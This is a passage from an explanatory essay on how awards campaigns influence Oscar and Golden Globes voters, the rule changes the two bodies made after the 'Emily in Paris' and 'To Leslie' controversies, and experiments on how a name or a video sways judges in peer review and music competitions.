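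Advertisements are easier to count because anyone can see them. According to Advanced Television's *Data* (2022), the tracking firm MediaRadar found nearly $53 million of "For Your Consideration" advertising between November 2021 and late March 2022, 7% more than in the previous season. Five companies accounted for 73% of it. If advertising still made up about half of campaign budgets, as in the four that Follows saw, the industry spent around $100 million on campaigns that season, at the bottom of the usual range. But MediaRadar worked from a sample, so the real total may be higher.

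### Press coverage of the nominees

Nobody has matched budgets to results, but Follows compared publicity with results in *Can media coverage predict who wins an Oscar?*. For every acting and directing nominee from 2010 to 2024, he counted the articles that mentioned them in four trade publications (Deadline, Variety, the Hollywood Reporter and Screen Daily) between September and the end of February. With five nominees in a category, the average nominee gets 20% of the mentions. Winning actors averaged 18.6% and winning directors only 15.3%.

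The most-mentioned nominee won five of the 60 acting awards and two of the 15 directing awards. If coverage had nothing to do with winning, the most-mentioned nominee would win about 12 of the acting awards on average, and five or fewer only about 1% of the time. So there may be a real negative relationship between coverage and winning, at least for actors.

Articles probably don't put voters off. Follows points out that the nominees who were already the most famous get the most coverage, and they may have other disadvantages. Spicer, in *I studied the evidence behind theories of Oscar success*, reports that earlier nominations help a contender but that a previous Oscar makes a nominee for best actor or actress much less likely to win again. The count also treats all articles alike. When offensive old posts by Karla Sofía Gascón, a best actress nominee, resurfaced in 2025, every article about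 them would have added to her share.

Matthew Belloni, who used to run the Hollywood Reporter and suggested the study, recalls that stars who avoided the magazine for most of the year wanted covers and interviews in awards season. His staff could never prove that the attention helped, and most of the awards coverage attracted few readers. Follows looked only at people who already had a nomination, so his data can't show whether coverage helps somebody get one, when a dozen or more contenders are competing for five places.

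### Prize-seeking as a lottery

A film's backers can also court voters by making the kind of film voters like. Unlike a campaign as defined earlier, this changes the work itself, and it is easier to measure than spending. Rossman and Schilke (2012), in *Close, But No Cigar*, compare it to buying a ticket in a Tullock lottery, economist Gordon Tullock's model of a contest in which every entrant puts up a stake, a larger stake improves the chance of winning, and the losers get nothing back. A studio's stake is partly the money it spends on the campaign and partly the wider audience it gives up by making a sombre historical drama.

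The paper opens with two dramas from December 2005. Both were set in the rural American West, had budgets of about $15 million and had Oscar campaigns. *Brokeback Mountain* received eight nominations and took $83 million at the American box office, while *The Three Burials of Melquiades Estrada* received none and took $9 million.

To test the idea on more than two films, Rossman and Schilke needed a measure of how hard each film was trying for an Oscar. They built one in three steps:

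1. They scored every genre and plot keyword on the Internet Movie Database by how many major nominations (for acting, writing, directing and best picture) had gone to films carrying that label in the previous five years. Drama, war, history and biography usually scored high, and horror and science fiction low.
2. They estimated how closely these scores, together with release date, age rating, type of distributor and the past nominations of the people involved, had tracked nominations over the same five years.
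3. They used those estimates to predict each new film's nominations. The prediction is the film's "Oscar appeal".

The score reflects a film's type but not its quality. The highest-scoring film, *Come See the Paradise* (1990), about the internment of Japanese Americans during the Second World War, received no nominations.

The main analysis covers 2,919 films from 1985 to 2009, about 10% of which had at least one major nomination. Rossman and Schilke compared each film's box office takings with its budget. Oscar appeal alone made no measurable difference, but among films with the same number of nominations, those with more appeal did worse. Their coefficients imply that a film two standard deviations above average in appeal earned about 17% less, relative to its budget, than a film with average appeal and the same number of nominations. Compared with no nominations, one nomination was associated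 with earnings about 67% higher relative to budget, and five with earnings nearly four times as high. On average the gains and losses cancelled out, as the lottery model predicts.

The snubbed films' 17% loss is modest next to the gain from even one nomination, though Rossman and Schilke call it large. The size of that gain is uncertain, because good films tend to attract both nominations and audiences. To check for this, Rossman and Schilke added a crude measure of quality, whether the critic Roger Ebert had given the film four stars, his top rating. The financial results hardly changed.

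In the same check, films that got four stars from Ebert received about five times as many nominations as films he rated lower that had equal Oscar appeal. Among films he rated alike, one extra standard deviation of Oscar appeal was also associated with nearly five times as many nominations. Ebert's ratings reflect one man's tastes, but if his top rating is a fair stand-in for merit, Academy members responded strongly to merit and about as strongly to the type of film.

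### Why spending and winning are hard to separate

Rossman and Schilke also had a sample of Oscar advertisements that ran in the Hollywood Reporter before the nominations, from 11 seasons between the 1980s and the 2000s. Matched with the films of those years, they give this result:

| | Films | Films with a major nomination | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertised | 301 | 103 | 34% |
| Not advertised in the sample | 996 | 27 | 3% |

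Advertised films were almost 13 times as likely as other films to receive a nomination. But studios choose which films to advertise, and the advertised films had far more Oscar appeal to begin with. Rossman and Schilke use the advertisements only as evidence of which films the studios thought had a chance.

Studios also spend more on films that they expect to do well. Tony Angellotti, a veteran awards strategist, told Joy Press that spending necessarily grows once a film is doing well, because it needs more advertising, screenings and events. If studios spent $20 million on films with a 30% chance of winning and $5 million on films with a 5% chance, the expensive campaigns would win six times as often even if the extra $15 million achieved nothing.

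Release dates show how misleading such a pattern can be. Rossman and Schilke estimate that a film released at Christmas gets about 18 times as many nominations as a similar film released on New Year's Day. But moving a dull comedy to December would not make it a contender. Studios hold the films they think can win until late in the year, which is why more than half of the best picture nominees that Follows checked, from ceremonies between 2000 and the early 2010s, came out in November or December.

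These studies could also underestimate the effect of campaigning. Belloni remembers stars in tight races asking for any coverage they could get. If the people who are behind campaign hardest, campaigning will look useless even if it helps. And if every serious contender spends about $20 million, their spending could differ too little to reveal even a large effect. To measure the effect, a researcher would need differences in spending that had nothing to do with a film's prospects, such as a cut made because the distributor lost its money on an unrelated venture. None of these studies had such data.

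Campaigners who doubt the power of money often point to Netflix. "If you could buy a best picture Oscar, Netflix would have won," one publicist told Press. The company has had a nominee every year since 2018 and has spent heavily, but had not won by late 2025. It lost again in 2026. *Academy Award Winners for 2026* (Turano, 2026) records that *One Battle After Another* beat nine other films, including Netflix's *Frankenstein*.

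That shows money doesn't guarantee the prize, but it is much weaker evidence about whether money helps. If ten films had an equal chance each year, a company with one nominee in each of eight contests would lose all eight 43% of the time. With two nominees a year, it would lose all eight 17% of the time. Netflix's campaigns may also have helped it get so many nominations. The awards writer Steve Pond estimates that fewer than 1,000 first-choice votes can secure a best picture nomination, and just over 200 a best actor nomination, so campaigners have fewer people to persuade at that stage than in the final vote.

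The actress Mo'Nique, who won best supporting actress in 2010 for *Precious* after declining to campaign, is the usual counterexample among individuals. But the film's distributor was still promoting it, and she had already won the Golden Globe, so she may have been far enough ahead to win without campaigning herself. A year later Melissa Leo paid for her own full-page advertisements and won the same award for *The Fighter*. The BBC says the advertisements worked, but she too had already won the Golden Globe. Neither case shows whether the actress would have won if she had done the opposite.

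### Earlier prizes and voters' nationality

Statisticians can predict winners quite well without knowing what anybody spent. Iain Pardoe of the University of Oregon built a model from past contests, using evidence such as a film's total nominations and the prizes it had already won. According to Follows, Pardoe expected the model to be right 93% of the time for best director and 77% of the time for best picture, best actor and best actress, if recent trends continued. Spicer cites an accuracy of 69% across the four categories. Guessing at random among five nominees would be right 20% of the time.

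Earlier prizes predict many Oscar wins. Of the 62 best picture winners from 1943 to 2004, 44 had already won a Golden Globe for best film, in either the drama or the musical and comedy category. The Directors Guild had already honoured 31 of the 40 winners from 1949 to 1988, and the Producers Guild had already honoured 10 of the 16 from 1989 to 2004.

This leaves late campaigning with limited room to change the result, especially for best director. In the budgets Follows saw, about 44% of the money went to the period after the nominations, when the guilds' choices were making the winner easier to predict. But studios also campaign for the earlier prizes. They count the cost of courting the Golden Globes and other ceremonies as part of an Oscar campaign, since an early win lets them present their film as the favourite. Two juries may therefore agree because they both recognised the best film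 or because the same publicists reached them both.

Some influences on the vote have nothing to do with publicity. *Genius begins at home* (Steffens, Haslam and colleagues, 2017) compared the Oscars for best actor and actress with the equivalent British awards, the BAFTAs, from 1968 onwards. The data covered 908 nominations and wins, according to the University of Queensland's *Psychology explains how to win an Oscar*. The odds that a winner was American were 2.10 times as high at the Oscars as at the BAFTAs, and the odds that a winner was British were 2.26 times as high at the BAFTAs as at the Oscars. Both prizes are supposed to go to the best performance regardless of nationality, so at least one group of voters, and probably both, favoured actors from its own country. The comparison cannot show how much each group contributed to the gap.

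In both countries the preference was stronger in the final awards than in the nominations. Americans received about two-thirds of the Oscar nominations and almost four-fifths of the Oscars, an odds ratio of 1.77. The ratio for British performers at the BAFTAs was 1.62. Steffens and colleagues think the preference grows as the honour becomes a clearer mark of quality. A simpler possible explanation for the Oscars is that the voters change, since actors choose the acting nominees and the whole Academy chooses the winners.

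Pacific Standard's *And the Oscar Goes to … an American* quotes another finding from the same research, that an American actor was 21 times more likely to be honoured for a film about American culture than for one about another culture. This appears to be a ratio of odds rather than of probabilities, because Americans made up 88% of the winners in films about American culture and 26% of the winners in films about other cultures, which gives an odds ratio of 21. Directors also tend to cast Americans in American stories, so much of the difference may arise before anyone votes.

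The Academy's voters have changed since most of these studies. Associated Press' *Film academy invites 529 new members, including Jenna Ortega, the Safdie brothers* (2026) reports that the Academy was 75% male and 92% white in 2015, and is 64% male and 75% white with the latest intake. It also reports that 22% of members live overseas. Their median age has barely changed. Using the 2026 membership list, Follows found that it was 64, compared with 62 in a Los Angeles Times study from 2012. Existing members grew older, but recruits with a median age of around 50 joined. He could find birth years for only 48% of members, and thinks the true median is slightly lower.

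In October 2026, *Oscar's Moneyball Pivot* (Rich, 2026) introduced Awards Almanac, a new site on which Follows has analysed nearly a century of Oscar data. Rich argues that winners such as *Parasite* and *Anora* are not the kind of film the old Academy rewarded, and that expensive campaigns may not have adapted to the change. Older statistical models may also be out of date, since Pardoe's figures cover winners only up to 2004 and Rossman and Schilke's cover films only up to 2009. Personal contact also reaches a smaller share of the Academy than it did. The 300 acquaintances whom Donna Gigliotti invited to see *Shakespeare in Love* were about 5% of the Academy in 1999 and would be less than 3% of it now.

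### Whether winners last

If campaigns often led voters to the wrong film, we might expect the winners' reputations to fade. Spicer describes an analysis that compared Oscar winners with three lists of the 100 best films ever made. Only 26% of the films on all three lists had won, and *Singin' in the Rain*, which regularly appears on such lists, was not nominated for best picture. Spicer takes this as a sign that Oscars do not necessarily go to the best films.

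The same figure can also support the voters' judgment. Assuming it refers to best picture, only one film a year can win, even in a year with three future classics. Rossman and Schilke's full sample has about 150 eligible films a year, and it leaves out animation, documentaries and foreign-language films. A film picked at random would have had less than a 1% chance of being a best picture winner, compared with 26% for the films on all three lists. The voters did far better than chance at picking films that lasted, though the prize itself probably helped some of them last, because winners stay in circulation and the people who draw up the lists know what won.

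Comparing each winner with the nominees it beat is more useful. In Entertainment Weekly's re-vote, insiders upheld 23 of 30 awards. If they had picked at random among five nominees, they would have upheld about six.

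## How the Golden Globes and the Academy tried to limit influence on voters

Awards organisers can decide who may contact voters, what voters may accept and what they must watch, although they can't measure how many votes a campaign changes any better than researchers can. The Golden Globes and the Academy have both rewritten their rules since 2021, each after nominations that embarrassed them. At the time of those nominations, 87 people voted on the Golden Globes, which honour film and television, and about 10,000 voted on the Oscars.

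### The trip to Paris

All 87 Golden Globes voters belonged to the Hollywood Foreign Press Association (HFPA), a group of journalists covering Hollywood for foreign outlets. In February 2021 the Los Angeles Times published an investigation of the association. *‘Emily in Paris’ creators flew Golden Globes judges to Paris* (Zoellner, 2021) summarises its best-known part. In 2019, 30 members travelled to France to visit the set of the comedy series *Emily in Paris*. They stayed two nights at the five-star Peninsula hotel, where rooms started at about $1,400 a night when the investigation appeared, and had lunch and a news conference in a private museum of fairground rides. "They treated us like kings and queens," one of them said. In early 2021 the series, which had drawn large audiences but lukewarm reviews, received two nominations, for best comedy or musical series and for its lead actress,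 Lily Collins.

The investigation showed that a company promoting a programme had entertained about a third of the voters at great expense, but not that this produced the nominations. Journalists from outside the association also went on the trip, according to Primetimer's *Emily in Paris baffling Golden Globes nominations*, so it was at least partly an ordinary press visit. The 57 members who did not go could also vote, and they may have liked the show for the same reasons as its large audience. One of them told the Times that the series did not belong on any list of the year's best, but that is one opinion among 57. The association replied that nobody had ever proved such allegations in court or in any investigation.

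The trip's effect on the vote can't be measured without comparing the ballots of members who went with those of members who didn't, and nobody has published them. Even a large difference would be hard to interpret, because the members who accepted the invitation may already have been more interested in the show. The visit could also have influenced voters in ways other than gratitude, since thirty of them had heard of the series, met the people making it and had a reason to write about it long before it reached the screen.

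### Why a small jury is cheap to court

At the published rate, two nights for 30 people would cost $84,000, before flights and meals. This is a rough figure because the Times gave the price in 2021, not what the company paid in 2019. The same two nights for the same share of a 10,000-member academy would cost about $9.7 million, nearly as much as Follows's estimate for an entire winning best picture campaign.

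Each vote also counts for more in a small group. At the Oscars, the 1,302 members of the actors' branch chose the acting nominees for the 2023 ceremony. The Nation's *Academy Fight Song* reports one campaign's calculation that 218 votes would guarantee a nomination even if every member voted. There are five places, so an actor with more than a sixth of the votes is safe, because six actors cannot all have more than a sixth. For the Globes' 87 voters, the same calculation gives 15 votes, half the number of voters who went to Paris. The Globes may have counted votes differently, but under any method a few friends could have decided the last nomination.

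A publicist can also get to know 87 people, remember what they like and telephone them, which nobody can do with 10,000. But an organiser can more easily make every member of a small jury watch everything and declare conflicts of interest, and a voter whose ballot might decide the prize has more reason to vote carefully.

Enlarging the electorate therefore makes hospitality more expensive but does little to limit advertising, since a full-page advertisement costs the same whether 100 or 10,000 voters read it. A larger electorate probably shifts some advantage from entrants with good personal connections to those with large budgets.

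### New voters and new owners at the Globes

The Times also found that the association, a tax-exempt non-profit, had paid its members more than a million dollars in recent years for sitting on committees (Michigan Public, 2021). The association also had no Black members. It agreed on reforms that May. In June two members resigned and called the effort "window-dressing", according to Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Golden Globes voters resign in protest*. In July the remaining members approved new policies on travel and conflicts of interest and gave up gifts and promotional items from studios, publicists and performers (TV Tonight, *HFPA bans freebies*, 2021). They also set up a hotline for complaints, with outside investigators.

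NBC did not broadcast the 2022 ceremony, and Fortune (2022) described a small private event with no red carpet or star presenters. That summer the HFPA began inviting voters from outside its membership and bound them to its *Golden Globe® Voter Code of Professional and Ethical Conduct* (2022). In 2023 it dissolved and sold the awards to the investor Todd Boehly and Jay Penske, whose company, Penske Media, owns Variety, Deadline and the Hollywood Reporter.

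The Golden Globes electorate grew to 300 journalists from 75 countries, and by May 2026 it had reached 500. The Globes require these voters to disclose conflicts of interest and refuse gifts. Giving a third of them the same treatment at the Paris hotel's rates would now cost about $480,000, much more than before but still affordable for a large studio.

Fifty members of the old association kept their votes and were offered $75,000 a year, according to Voux Mag's *The Golden Globes' ethics are worse than ever* (2025). The salary gave a sixth of the 300 voters a reason to please the owners, who had business interests of their own, although it did not favour any particular entrant and might have made voters less interested in free hotel rooms. The Globes ended the payments in 2025 and acknowledged that the payments could add to a perception of bias.

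In 2025 the Globes introduced a prize for podcasts, and the analytics company Luminate, which Penske Media also owns, chose the 25 that could compete. *Penske and the Podcasters* (Darcy, 2025) reported from internal documents that Penske was trying to sell promotional packages to the eligible shows. One package was priced at $75,000, according to The Independent. A reporter at The Ankler who saw the sales slides confirmed that Variety was offering podcasts ways to market themselves to Globes voters. It is unclear whether any podcast bought a package or won votes with one. Even so, Penske stood to earn money from choosing the contestants, covering them in its papers and selling them access to the voters. Luminate compiled the list again in October 2026, this time with 30 podcasts, according to *Best Podcasts Eligible for the 84th Golden Globes® Revealed* (Lee, 2026).

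The owners also charge campaigners for ordinary contact with voters. The campaign guidelines that the Golden Globes (2026) issued in May bar campaigners from writing to voters directly about the awards. Campaigners must use approved mailing houses and submit each message for approval. The Globes charge $1,200 for each email and $5,000 for putting a film or programme on the voters' viewing platform, and the mailing houses and the platform's operator add their own fees. The guidelines don't limit the number of emails. These sums are small for a studio that spends $20 million on a campaign, but they matter to a film with no budget. The fees also give the Globes, which regulate the campaigning, a reason to want more of it.

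The Paris trip, with its two nights at the Peninsula, would probably break the current rules, which ban gifts of monetary value as well as air and train vouchers for promotional events. But Globes voters are still working journalists, and the guidelines exempt premieres, press screenings and news conferences held when a film or series comes out, where studios can still introduce voters to the stars.

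In July 2026 the former owners of the Globes sued Penske Media and others over the sale, seeking at least $150 million (Dalton, 2026, *Former Golden Globes owners sue Penske Media alleging fraud in acquisition*). They allege that Boehly and Penske secretly started the boycott of the Globes and used Penske's publications to fuel it so that they could buy the awards cheaply. The present owners call the suit absurd, and no court has ruled on the claims. If the allegation is true, part of the pressure for reform was a campaign, though that pressure began with findings by the Los Angeles Times, which is not a Penske publication.

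### Andrea Riseborough's nomination

The Academy's own controversy involved almost no money. *To Leslie*, a drama that cost less than $1 million and took 19 days to shoot, had earned about $27,000 at the American box office by January 2023. Its star, Andrea Riseborough, was respected but not famous. Shortly before the nominations, her manager, Jason Weinberg, and the actress Mary McCormack, who was married to the film's director, asked well-known actors for help. According to *The Oscars looked into it* (Coyle, 2023), six of them, including Kate Winslet and Amy Adams, held screenings. Many others praised Riseborough on social media, and on 24 January she was nominated for best actress.

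Forecasters had expected Viola Davis and Danielle Deadwyler, two Black actresses, to be nominated, but neither was. Critics argued that Riseborough had benefited from a network of famous friends that few actors could match. Chinonye Chukwu, who directed Deadwyler in *Till*, wrote of an industry committed to "upholding whiteness". Fortune (2023) reported that the playwright Jeremy O. Harris responded to complaints about the campaign by saying that the same thing happens in private every night, from October, for every film with a chance. The Nation pointed out that *Till* also had wealthy and well-connected backers.

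No spending rule would have stopped this campaign, because it relied on friendship. It also drew attention to a neglected performance. Critics had praised the film, but most actors would probably never have watched it without the emails and invitations.

The actress Frances Fisher wrote on social media that Davis and Deadwyler were "locks", meaning certain to be nominated, and encouraged people to vote for Riseborough. Her argument had nothing to do with who gave the best performance, and she was wrong about the other two actresses, since neither was nominated. Without vote counts, nobody knows whether the post kept either actress from being nominated, or whether Riseborough got in narrowly or easily.

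The Academy investigated the campaign for Andrea Riseborough in *To Leslie* and let her nomination stand. Its chief executive, Bill Kramer, said the review had found social media and outreach tactics "that caused concern", and promised clearer rules. The Academy issued them in May. The Los Angeles Times' *Andrea Riseborough flap prompts most significant Oscar campaign rules change in decades* (2023) called them the biggest overhaul since the regulations began in 1994. The new rules limited hosted screenings before the nominations, restricted endorsements by the Academy's governors and created a process for reporting violations. They also let films with budgets below $10 million apply for a cheaper place on the Academy's streaming service for voters. The discount did most for films like *To Leslie*, because voters could more easily see them without famous friends promoting them.

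### What the Academy restricts

The Academy revised its campaign rules in 2023 in *Awards Campaign Promotional Regulations for the 96th Academy Awards®* and kept most of the changes in the next year's edition, *Awards Campaign Promotional Regulations for the 97th Academy Awards*. Film companies may send promotional messages to members only through approved mailing houses, and may send only one email per film per week. The email may include a plain synopsis of up to 300 characters, the names of eligible people and details of where to see the film. It may not include praise for the film, quotes from reviews, pleas to watch it or a personal signature. In its guidance, the Academy also rules out images and asks for plain type on a solid background.

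Such an email can tell a voter that a film exists, but it may not call the film a masterpiece and can do very little else to shape how the voter sees it. The handwritten invitations that Miramax asked for in 1999 would clearly break the rules. But the regulations don't limit a campaign's total spending or its advertising in the trade press, which made up more than half of the budgets Follows saw. A company can still print a critic's praise across a magazine cover.

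Companies may not give members anything of monetary value. At screenings before the nominations, they may serve reception food and drink but not a sit-down meal. From the nominations until voting ends, they may not offer any hospitality. Banning even small gifts fits Malmendier and Schmidt's finding that smaller gifts were no safer than larger ones. By the same reasoning, the exception for reception food looks like a weakness, although voters may not see a drink at a crowded reception as much of a personal favour.

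Personal contact is harder to regulate. A film may have up to four hosted screenings before the nominations and none afterwards, but there is no limit on question-and-answer sessions. Individuals may hold private parties to celebrate a film as long as no film company pays for or organises them. Members may praise a film and urge others to see it, but they may not reveal their votes or ask anyone to vote for or against a contender. Yet a member who hears a close friend say "I loved her in this, please watch it" will understand that the friend would like them to vote for her.

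Much of the *To Leslie* campaign would therefore still be possible. Fisher's post would break the rules, and the film's representatives could not organise unlimited hosted screenings. But actors who admired Riseborough could still praise her online and invite friends to watch the film at home.

The Academy can punish violations by cutting off a company's access to the mailing houses, disqualifying a film, withdrawing a nomination or expelling a member. It has withdrawn nominations over campaigning before, according to Coyle. Anyone may complain, but complainants must give the Academy their names, which it will keep confidential on request. Its awards committee considers serious cases, and only the board of governors can approve withdrawing a nomination. The rules are likely to work best against the most formal kinds of contact, because a complainant can forward a forbidden email but has no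 such record of a conversation at a party.

The organisers also have to anticipate methods that nobody has tried yet. In its 2021 regulations, the Academy warned campaigners not to assume that a tactic was acceptable just because the rules did not mention it. It left the warning out of the 2023 revision and restored it in the next edition. The Globes have a similar clause.

The two sets of rules now resemble each other closely, except on email and hospitality after the nominations:

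| | Golden Globes, rules of May 2026 | Academy, rules for the 2025 ceremony |
|---|---|---|
| Voters | 500 | More than 10,000 |
| Emails | No limit, at $1,200 each plus mailing costs | One per film per week |
| Review quotes in emails | Banned | Banned |
| Gifts | Banned, except for items such as screenplays and "making of" books | Banned |
| Hosted screenings before nominations | Up to four for Globes voters only | Up to four |
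| Receptions after nominations | None with cast or filmmakers at screenings | None at screenings |

In April 2025 the Academy added a rule that bars members and film companies from publicly disparaging a film's techniques or subject matter (*Awards Rules and Campaign Promotional Regulations Approved for 98th Oscars®*, 2025). The rule applies to public communications, such as social media posts, so it would probably not cover private remarks to voters, which were part of what DreamWorks complained about in 1999. Members already could not ask one another to vote against a film, in public or in private.

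### Compulsory viewing

A more ambitious measure in the same announcement requires members to watch every nominee in a category before voting on it in the final round, starting with the March 2026 ceremony. The Academy's streaming service records what each member has played. Members who saw a film elsewhere, such as at a cinema or festival, fill in a form saying when and where.

The other rules restrict what campaigners do, whereas this one reduces what they can gain by getting their own film seen. Suppose everyone who has watched both of two films considers them equally good. Publicity has persuaded 90% of voters to watch the first and only 60% to watch the second, and seeing one doesn't affect a voter's chance of seeing the other. If people vote only for films they have seen, the 36% who have seen just the first vote for it, the 6% who have seen just the second vote for that one, and the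 54% who have seen both split evenly. The first film wins by 63% to 33%, and the remaining 4% have seen neither. Under the new rule, only the 54% who have seen both may vote, and the films tie.

In this example, nearly half the electorate drops out, although in practice many members would catch up on the films they had missed. Watching ten best picture nominees takes around 20 hours, so members with little free time may skip the category. Those who remain are better informed, but a smaller electorate costs less to campaign to. They may also differ from the rest of the Academy, perhaps because more of them are retired or between jobs.

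The checks are weak because a member can start a film and leave the room, or lie on the form. A member who watches all ten films attentively can still be swayed by months of articles about which one deserves to win, or vote for a friend.

The largest gap in the viewing requirement is that, in most categories, it doesn't apply when members choose the nominees. Hundreds of films compete, so members could hardly watch them all. But at this stage a film needs fewer votes, and obscure films depend most on recommendations, as *To Leslie* did. In the animated short film category, however, members must see all 15 shortlisted films before voting on the nominations. Shortlists make compulsory viewing practical, but someone must first choose which films go on them.

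There is no good evidence yet on whether the rule has changed a result. Only one ceremony has taken place under it, and without vote counts we cannot tell whether *One Battle After Another* would have won best picture anyway. The Academy could test the rule's effect privately by comparing the ballots of members who had already seen every nominee with those of members who watched the rest because of the rule.

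In May 2026 the Academy changed its rules slightly. *Awards Rules and Campaign Promotional Regulations Approved for 99th Oscars®* (2026) requires anyone voting in the final round for visual effects to watch three-minute reels that show shots before and after the effects were added. The cinematography shortlist, which could previously have as few as 10 films, will now always have 20. The changes to campaigning were minor. Discussions at screenings before the nominations may now have two moderators instead of one, and invitations must include a contact for questions about disabled access.

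Good visual effects are often invisible in the finished film, so the effects reels should help voters judge them. But the effects teams choose the shots, much as the prosecutor in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example chooses the tests, and the Academy now requires every voter in the category to watch the reels.

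## Experiments that change the presentation and keep the work the same

Researchers can't use Oscar records to separate the effect of a campaign from the appeal of the film. They can avoid this problem by giving different judges the same work under different names, or by letting some judges see a performance that others only hear. If they assign enough judges to the versions at random, they can attribute a clear difference in verdicts to the presentation. Researchers have run such experiments with scientific papers and musical performances and, more recently, with AI models as the judges.

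### A Nobel laureate's name on a paper

Before publishing a paper, a journal's editor usually asks other researchers to review it. *Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) used a real submission to test how much the author's name matters to these reviewers. Vernon Smith, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2002, had written a finance paper with Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher. Smith had about 54,000 citations and Inoua had 42. Both worked at Chapman University, so the experimenters could change the author's name without changing the institution.

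The editor of the *Journal of Behavioral and Experimental Finance*, a co-author of the study, invited 3,299 researchers to review the paper. Some invitations named Smith as the corresponding author, some named Inoua and the rest named nobody. No reviewer saw both names. The paper had never appeared online, so they could not look up who had written it.

Smith's name made people more willing to review the paper. Among the 2,611 people who replied, 38.5% accepted when the invitation named him, compared with 30.7% when it named nobody and 28.5% when it named Inoua. The gap between the last two figures could easily be due to chance. The editor needed 507 invitations to collect 107 reports under Smith's name, and 781 to collect 114 under Inoua's.

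In all, 821 people agreed to review and 534 sent in reports. People who say yes to a Nobel laureate may differ from people who say yes to a stranger, so the main comparison uses only the 313 reviewers whose invitations named nobody. If they learned of an author at all, it was from the manuscript. They recommended:

| Name on the manuscript | Reports | Reject | Major revision | Minor revision | Accept |
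|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inoua | 101 | 65% | 25% | 8% | 2% |
| None | 110 | 48% | 28% | 22% | 2% |
| Smith | 102 | 23% | 19% | 38% | 21% |

All three rejection rates differ from one another by more than chance would explain. The first round matters a great deal at this journal because it eventually publishes 93% of the papers it sends back for revision. If an editor asked two of these reviewers and advanced the paper only if neither recommended rejection, the paper would pass the first round 60% of the time under Smith's name, 27% with no name and 12% under Inoua's.

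Reviewers who saw Smith's name also gave higher marks on specific points, such as whether the information was new and whether the data supported the conclusions. Huber and colleagues attribute this to a halo effect, in which a good impression of a person influences judgments about things one has not checked. They doubt that reviewers were trying to please Smith, because their reports were anonymous.

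Reviewers have a reason to consider an author's reputation, because few people can check every step of a paper and a long record of good work is some evidence that the unchecked steps are sound. But the editor already knows who the authors are and wants the reviewer's opinion of the paper itself. If reviewers let reputation affect their verdicts, an editor who also takes it into account counts it twice.

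The experiment can't show which group judged the paper correctly. Reviewers who saw no name split almost evenly over whether to reject it, and nobody has an independent measure of its merit. The experiment also used only one paper, whose two authors differ in more than fame. *Pandora's Box* (2023), a round-up of recent research, mentions racial bias as a possible factor, since Smith's name looks American and Inoua comes from Niger. Such bias could help explain why the paper did worse under Inoua's name than under no name, but it less naturally explains why the paper did so much better under Smith's.

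Inoua's disadvantage was smaller when the invitation to review named him. The reviewers who still agreed to review were milder, and their verdicts did not differ significantly from those on the anonymous paper, but Smith kept his advantage. Journals that name the author in the invitation may therefore harm unknown researchers less than the table suggests, but they still favour famous ones. Huber and colleagues recommend hiding authors' names from reviewers throughout.

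### Why a university's name made little difference

A much larger experiment found almost no effect of prestige. Nielsen, Baker and colleagues (2021), in *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review*, asked 4,147 scientists in six fields to rate a paper's abstract. Everyone in a field read the same text, but the author was listed as working at a prestigious American university, a less prestigious American one or a less prestigious one abroad. Like Huber and colleagues, the researchers registered their plans in advance, so they could not pick out the most striking comparison afterwards.

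On a scale from 4 to 20, the analysis ruled out an average effect of more than about 0.28 points in either direction. Of 36 comparisons between versions, two were statistically significant, about as many as chance would produce. In one of the two, political scientists were less willing to put an abstract in a conference programme when it came from the more prestigious university, the opposite of a bias towards prestige. Inattention doesn't seem to explain the lack of a clear effect, since the results were similar among participants who passed a check on whether they had noticed the affiliation.

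Nielsen and colleagues put the largest plausible effect on ratings in their experiment at about a tenth of a standard deviation. If reviewers' opinions of the finance paper followed a bell curve, replacing Inoua's name with Smith's moved the average opinion by a little over one standard deviation, roughly ten times as much.

The most likely reason the results differ is that a Nobel laureate's name is a much stronger cue than a university's. Every large university employs both good and mediocre researchers, so an affiliation is weak evidence of a particular paper's quality. Huber and colleagues kept the university the same, and Nielsen and colleagues changed only the affiliation, so the two results don't contradict each other.

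The setting probably mattered too. Nielsen and colleagues point out that their participants were answering an online survey with no consequences, and that reviewers with more at stake might respond differently. Some earlier studies of real reviewing that they summarise found an effect of institutions. At one computer science conference, each of 500 papers went to two reviewers who could see the authors' identities and two who could not. The reviewers who could were more likely to accept papers from top-ranked universities. A study of 13,000 abstracts submitted to the American Heart Association also found that prestigious American institutions did relatively better when reviewers knew where the authors worked. Those texts were short too, so brevity can't be the whole explanation. But an experiment at the *American Economic Review* found no such effect, and the evidence on institutions remains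 mixed.

Survey participants were also told to read the abstract. Prestige may have more influence earlier, when busy researchers decide what to read, as the replies to Smith's invitation suggest.

### Picking the winner from a silent video

In 2013 Chia-Jung Tsay, a classically trained musician and researcher at University College London, published experiments that cast doubt on whether juries judge musicians by their sound, as musicians tend to assume. Vogt, Gutzmann and Kopiez (2026), in *When eyes outvote ears*, summarise her work and repeat the test with new recordings.

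Tsay first offered people a cash bonus for identifying the winners of music competitions and let them choose what to base their guesses on. Most chose sound alone. Another 27% accepted a smaller bonus to get video with sound, and only about one in seven chose silent video. She then gave other participants six-second clips of the top three finalists in ten international competitions. Random guesses would be right a third of the time. Novices who watched silent video picked the winner 46% to 53% of the time, while those who only heard the music did worse than chance. Professional musicians did no better than the novices. Tsay recruited them from conservatories, orchestras and music organisations, according to Medical Xpress (2013).

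Clothes and faces can't fully account for this. When Tsay reduced the videos to moving outlines, people still picked the winner 49% of the time. In another experiment she asked people watching silent video which of the three players looked most passionate, and they named the actual winner 60% of the time.

All these experiments used the same ten competitions, so adding participants could not show whether the result held for other recordings. Three later studies changed the clips:

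- Mehr, Scannell and Winner (2018), in *Sight-over-sound judgments of music performances are replicable effects with limited interpretability*, first reused nine of Tsay's ten sets. They then tried new clips of winners and runners-up, and finally paired winners with players whom the juries had eliminated in earlier rounds.
- Samma, Honda and Fujii (2025), in *Sight-over-sound effect depends on interaction between evaluators’ musical experience*, used Japanese high school brass bands. The bands in each set played the same passage and appeared from similar camera angles.
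- Vogt and colleagues used four violin competitions, again matching the passage and the camerawork, with clips of 16 to 25 seconds.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers in each study, with one of Tsay's experiments on novices and one on professionals for comparison.

| Clips and participants | Chance | Silent video | Sound only | Video with sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tsay, novices | 33 | 46 | 29 | 35 |
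| Tsay, professional musicians | 33 | 47 | 26 | 30 |
| Mehr and colleagues, Tsay's clips | 33 | 39 | 30 | 36 |
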